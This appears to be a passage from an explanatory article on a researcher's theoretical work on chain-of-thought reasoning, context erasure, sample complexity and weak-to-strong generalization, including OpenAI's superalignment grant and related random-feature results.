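These experiments test what training finds, while the theorem covers only what some setting of the weights can do. The training was unusually favorable, with an unlimited supply of correct, hand-designed chains. For the models that wrote steps, the researchers measured how often every token was right when the model was given the correct earlier tokens. This is a reasonable test of expressive power, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would discover such steps for itself.

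### Long reasoning in a short context

Every written step takes up space in the context window, the stretch of text a model can attend to at once. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets a model erase text it no longer needs. The model writes one marker when it starts a subtask, a second before the subtask's answer and a third after it. When the third appears, a fixed rule deletes the intermediate steps and the markers but keeps the answer. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, like function calls in a computer program.

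The team, which included Li, tested this on three kinds of puzzle. The first is to determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The second adds conditions that must hold for every value or for at least one. The third is Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which of five neighbors owns the fish. All models had a 2,048-token window, and the researchers cut off longer sequences.

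| Task | Longest sequence, full chain | Longest sequence, with erasing | Accuracy, full chain | Accuracy, with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50% | 100% |
| Formula with "every" and "some", 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 61% or 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 × 5 | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25% | 97% |

The paper reports 61% in its text but 73% in its results table for the second task. The model for Einstein's puzzle had only 25 million parameters. It was trained specifically for this puzzle, on 10,000 examples with solutions written out by a known algorithm, so its success does not show that a general language model would choose correctly what to erase. Although 97% of its answers were right, only 78% of its steps matched the algorithm's.

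In theory, erasing reduces the context to about the size of the memory the computation needs. If an ordinary computation takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, a transformer with PENCIL can reproduce it by writing about *T* tokens with a context of about *S*, up to constant factors. A standard chain of thought needs a context of about *T*.

The model summarizes its text only when the text has grown to twice the length of its summary. If the summary always takes 100 tokens, the model writes at least 100 new tokens between summaries, so summarizing at most roughly doubles the total number of tokens it writes. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), by other researchers, combines this rule with a memory outside the context.

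*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) goes further by giving each subtask its own context. The model calls a copy of itself with a question, and the original context stays in storage until the copy returns an answer. The active context then needs to hold only the input and text whose length is proportional to the logarithm of *T*.

One way to see how this is possible is to ask what a computer's memory holds at a given place and time. The answer depends on what that place and its two neighbors held one step earlier, so one question leads to three more. Each question needs to name only a place and a time, and 20 binary digits are enough to name any time in a million steps.

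The saving can greatly increase the use of other resources. Going ten steps back produces 59,049 questions about only 21 different places, because the basic model does not store answers for reuse. The chain of waiting contexts can also become as long as the computation. Recursion cannot shrink a long document that the model has to read in full.

Yang, Srebro and Li also proved that no method confined to a single sequence can do better than summarization, and that one level of recursion is enough to match it. Deeper recursion covers all problems solvable in exponential time, which complexity theorists believe is a larger set. In tests on logical formulas and 4 × 4 Go, recursion improved accuracy on long problems. As with PENCIL, the models learned from traces of a known search procedure.

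### How many examples full reasoning takes

A model may be able to express a long chain of reasoning but need too many examples to learn it. This problem seems to get worse as the chain gets longer. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each token wrong, and the errors are independent, it will get a 1,000-token chain entirely right only 37% of the time.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), by Joshi, Vardi, Li and colleagues, set up a framework for this problem. A single fixed rule produces every token from the text so far, and the learner sees either the whole chain or only the final answer. When the learner sees whole chains, the paper's general bound on the number of examples needed still grew with the logarithm of the chain's length.

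Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed this dependence. To get all but a fraction ε of new chains completely right, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs at most a constant times

(*d* + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The number *d*, called the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible one-token rules is. If there are only two tokens, it is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of outputs. For rules that output 1 whenever a number exceeds some cutoff, *d* is 1. An earlier bound that did not depend on length used a different measure, which is infinite even for these simple rules.

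The formula does not depend on the length of the chain. A longer chain has more places for an error, but it also gives the learner more outputs of the same rule. In general, no learner can improve the dependence on *d*, because a chain of one token is an ordinary prediction problem that needs this many examples.

The proof needed a new measure of flexibility because *d* can rise when one moves from single tokens to whole chains. With help from ChatGPT, Li found a small example where *d* rises from 2 to at least 3, and he checked it himself. He replaced *d* with a "parity dimension", based on patterns that cancel in pairs, which is never larger than *d* and never rises when one moves from tokens to chains.

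The assumptions are strong. Some deterministic rule in the set must reproduce every training chain without error. The learner must see every step, and new problems must come from the same source as the training examples. Li leaves noisy chains, partly visible chains, random rules and efficient algorithms as open problems.

Li showed that a learner that picks at random among all the rules that fit the training chains can need a number of examples that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the maximum chain length. His optimal learner avoids this growth, but for every new question it has to consider all the chains that the possible rules could produce on that question and on the training questions. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, credit Li with settling the optimal rate but call this learner "far from practical".

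Their alternative trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at every token. Each predictor may fail somewhere along a chain, but at each step most of them are usually right. With δ = 0.05, the method needs 16 predictors for chains of 1,000 tokens and 26 for chains of a million. It matches Li's rate for a two-token vocabulary and comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum for larger finite vocabularies. It still requires a training procedure that always finds a rule in the set that reproduces every training chain. Nobody has proved that gradient descent or Adam does this for transformers.

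## Weak-to-strong generalization and Li's statements on alignment

Li's bound for learning chains of thought assumes that every training example is correct. He has also studied what a model can learn from a teacher that makes mistakes. Of all his research, this work comes closest to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

### The OpenAI grant and Li's public remarks

In April 2024 Li and Arora received a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI to study weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student model learns only from a weaker teacher's labels but becomes more accurate than the teacher. According to TTIC's *Research Highlight*, a profile of Li, OpenAI chose 50 of 2,700 applicants. Li's CV lists the grant under 2025, but OpenAI stopped taking applications in February 2024, so TTIC's date is more plausible. In its call for applications, *Superalignment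 Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered between $100,000 and $2 million per grant and welcomed researchers new to alignment.

Li told TTIC that machine learning has traditionally relied on strong supervisors, such as humans, to train weaker models, but that humans become "weak supervisors" as AI systems surpass them. He asked "how can humans steer and trust AI systems that are more intelligent than them?" He noted that OpenAI had found plain fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a task) on weak labels to be insufficient. He planned to work out the theory and design new algorithms.

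His question is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's call, "how can humans steer and trust AI systems much smarter than them?" The phrase "weak supervisors" also appears in OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). Li was describing a project that OpenAI had funded, so his remarks are weak evidence of how serious or urgent he thinks the problem is.

TTIC's profile also says that superintelligence could arrive within the next decade. This statement is in TTIC's words, not Li's, and closely resembles a sentence in OpenAI's announcement.

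Li appears to have made no other public statement on AI risk or policy. On his homepage, he lists research interests, papers, awards and talks, including one on recursive models at the Simons Institute in June 2026, but nothing on either subject. He gave no reasons for his move to Meta, so it doesn't show what his views are.

### OpenAI's experiment

The research behind the grants is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels alone. They separately fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. If the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels and 90% after training on correct answers, the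 larger model trained on those labels has recovered half of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained by a teacher of about GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a step in the usual method of aligning chatbots, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues improved the language results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not solve the problem with human preferences.

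When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors, sometimes within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks and about 5 on preferences. But Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that moment, and people supervising a superhuman system would not have them.

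The experiment did not explain why the student outperformed its teacher. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, so the weak labels may only have had to indicate which task to do. Li and his collaborators asked whether a student could also outperform its teacher simply by being larger.

### A small teacher and a very wide student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (ICML 2025), by Medvedev, Lyu, Yu, Arora, Li and Srebro, showed that weak-to-strong generalization can occur even in random feature networks. The paper acknowledges OpenAI's grant to Li and Arora.

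The teacher and student are both random feature networks, which have two layers, but the first is random and fixed, so only the second is trained. The teacher has few units, while the student has far more (infinitely many in most of the theory). The teacher is trained on unlimited correctly labeled data until it reaches the lowest error its features allow, so all its remaining error comes from its small size. The student's second-layer weights all start at zero, and it is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

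Because its features are fixed, the student always stays in the kernel regime, and its training has an exact solution. The teacher's answer splits into components along separate directions, each of which the student learns at its own speed. Let *c*ₖ be the teacher's component in direction *k*, *s*ₖ the student's, and λₖ the speed. In gradient flow, the gap closes at a rate proportional to its size:

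d*s*ₖ/d*t* = λₖ(*c*ₖ − *s*ₖ), which gives *s*ₖ(*t*) = (1 − e^(−λₖ*t*)) *c*ₖ

The factor in brackets starts at 0 and rises toward 1. The speeds depend on the student's features and the inputs, not on the labels.

Suppose there are only two directions and the truth is (1, 0). The teacher has a single random feature that mixes the directions in the ratio 3 to 1, so its answer has to be a multiple of (3, 1). The multiple closest to the truth is (0.9, 0.3), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A wide student has so many random features that their mixtures average out, and it can learn each direction separately. If the speeds are 1 and 0.01, training goes as follows:

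| Time | Student's answer | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.57, 0.003) | 0.186 |
| 5 | (0.89, 0.015) | 0.0115 |
| 50 | (0.90, 0.118) | 0.024 |
| 500 | (0.90, 0.298) | 0.099 |
| Never stops | (0.90, 0.300) | 0.100 |

At time 5, the student has learned 99% of the teacher's first component and only 5% of the second, which is pure error. The student's error is almost nine times lower than the teacher's. Early stopping is essential in this setting because a student that trains forever copies the teacher exactly and loses its advantage.

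The student gains only because the teacher's error lies mostly in the slow direction. A teacher with the answer (0.7, 0.1) has the same error of 0.10, but mostly in the fast direction, and its student would still have an error of 0.093 at time 5. The hard part of the proof was showing that a large random feature teacher makes most of its errors in slow directions. The theory also requires the truth to lie entirely in fast directions.

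### How much the student gains

Medvedev and colleagues scaled the errors so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. They first considered networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the function to be learned is a polynomial with only even-degree terms and possibly a linear term. As the teacher network grows, the student's error shrinks as a fraction of the teacher's.

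They obtained a more precise rate by assuming Gaussian universality, which means that replacing the features with matching Gaussian variables would not change the expected error. Under this assumption, the student's error is at most about the teacher's error to the power 1.49 when there are more than 200 input dimensions. For linear networks in which the relevant inputs vary much more than the others, they proved an exponent of 2 without the assumption. If constants and logarithms are ignored, a teacher with an error of 0.01 would have a student with an error of about 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

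A version of the linear result covers teachers whose error does not shrink as the networks grow. It guarantees that the student's error is at most 100 times the square of the teacher's. Because of the factor of 100, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the teacher's error is below 0.01.

In simulations with 32 inputs, the team trained ReLU students with 16,384 units on the answers of teachers with 16 to 256 units. The fitted exponent was 1.85, better than the theorem guarantees. For linear networks it was 2.03, very close to the theory. These fits use the best stopping time for each teacher, which the researchers could find only by comparing the student with the ground truth. The theorems give a stopping time that doesn't depend on the labels, but calculating it requires knowing how complex the ground truth is. The theory explains why early stopping helps but does not solve the practical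 difficulty OpenAI had met.

### The quadratic limit

An exponent of 2 is the best possible. If the teacher's error is *L*, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is at least

¼(√(1 + 3*L*) − √(1 − *L*))²

This is at least ¾*L*². In the two-direction example the bound is 0.0092, and the student's lowest error is 0.0106, at about time 7. If the teacher's error is 0.9, barely better than always answering zero, the student's error is at least about 0.65, so a strong student of this kind cannot learn to give good answers from such a teacher's labels.

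The limit holds for any stopping time and any set of student features, including pretrained ones. It also covers many training methods other than gradient flow. The only condition is that neither model could fit its own training labels better by shrinking its answers toward zero. Gradient flow that starts from zero always meets this condition.

A natural way to try to get around the limit is to use a chain of students, each learning from the one before. Burns and colleagues had tried this with models of increasing size, and it helped on chess puzzles. The bound for a single student does not extend to a chain, but a simpler obstacle is that the answers cannot grow along the chain, because a student that starts from zero never gives answers larger overall than its teacher's.

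The size of an answer here is the square root of its average square, so the truth has size 1. A teacher with error *L* has answers of size at most √(1 − *L*), and the answers of every later student in the chain are at most that large. For *L* = 0.9, this limit is about 0.32, so each student's distance from the truth is at least about 0.68 and its squared error at least about 0.47. In general, every student's error is at least (1 − √(1 − *L*))², which is never less than ¼*L*². A chain may therefore beat the limit for a single student, but only by a constant factor.

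| Teacher's error | Lowest possible error, one student | Lower bound for any chain of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Neither limit applies to a student whose training starts from a pretrained predictor instead of zero. If the student in the example starts at (1, 0), its predictions are correct before it sees any labels, however bad the teacher is. Medvedev and colleagues compare this to a Chinese speaker who learns to pronounce Chinese names from a colleague who doesn't speak Chinese. The limits still apply to a student that has pretrained features but trains a new last layer from zero.

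This exemption matters for alignment because the strong models people want to supervise are pretrained. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees a large gain for a fine-tuned GPT-4.

### Where the quadratic rate fails

In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette, of McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, closed much of the gap between 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks, working on a topic Srebro had suggested. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for both errors at every stopping time. The exponent reaches 2 when the target function is a single spherical harmonic, a wave-like pattern on the sphere whose degree measures how finely it varies. This result also assumes Gaussian universality. Medvedev and colleagues had suspected that their own bound was too cautious, and the result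 confirms this for these targets.

Mixed patterns are harder. Suppose the truth is mostly a degree-2 pattern with a small degree-4 part, and let *d* be the number of inputs. A teacher with *d*³ units is too small to represent the degree-4 part. If that part accounts for about 1/*d* of the truth's average square, the teacher's error is also about 1/*d*. No stopping time then reduces the student's error by more than a constant factor, because the student can remove errors that the teacher added but cannot recover the missing degree-4 part.

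With *d*⁵ units, the teacher can represent both patterns. But if the degree-4 part is extremely small, the best stopping time for one pattern is wrong for the other. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also copied the degree-4 errors that the teacher made while fitting the main pattern. The best exponent is then 5/3. Ignoring constants, for *d* = 10 the teacher's error would be 0.001 and the student's would be 0.00001, which is ten times what the student's error would be with an exponent of 2.

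Oliveira and Paquette also found that when the teacher can represent every part of the truth, a range of stopping times gives an improvement that grows as a power of *d*. Stopping does not have to be perfectly timed to help, though the largest gain may require it.

### Different features and pretraining

In the random feature theory, teacher and student have the same kind of features and differ only in how many they have. Other researchers emphasize differences in what the two models represent. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Jiping Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that a student copies only the teacher errors that its own main features can express. It can then fit the teacher's wrong labels on the training examples and still outperform the teacher on new data, so early stopping is not always necessary. The infinitely wide student in Medvedev's theory can express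 all of its teacher's errors, so its training has to stop early.

Xue and colleagues turned this idea into a measure that compares the two models' features without using correct labels. In experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, the measure correlated strongly with how well students did. These experiments are more direct evidence about language models than the simulations with random features.

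Romano Li and Xunfan Cai build on the same idea in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026). They construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. They also prove that even unlimited unlabeled data is not always enough to determine which supervisor is better for a given student, so in practice some correct labels may be necessary.

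Fixed features are another simplification, since fine-tuning can change a model's features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied a student that learns its own features. With plenty of data, the student corrected many of the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but in experiments it lost nearly all of this advantage when training continued until it fitted every label. Early stopping can therefore also help outside the kernel regime. With less data, but not too little, the student could fit all the wrong labels and still generalize well.

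*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) comes closest to the case that Medvedev's limit leaves out. In one of its models, the task has an easy part, specific to that task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A student that learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher without losing the hard part. It then gets right what its teacher could not represent at all, which a student that starts from zero cannot do by stopping early.
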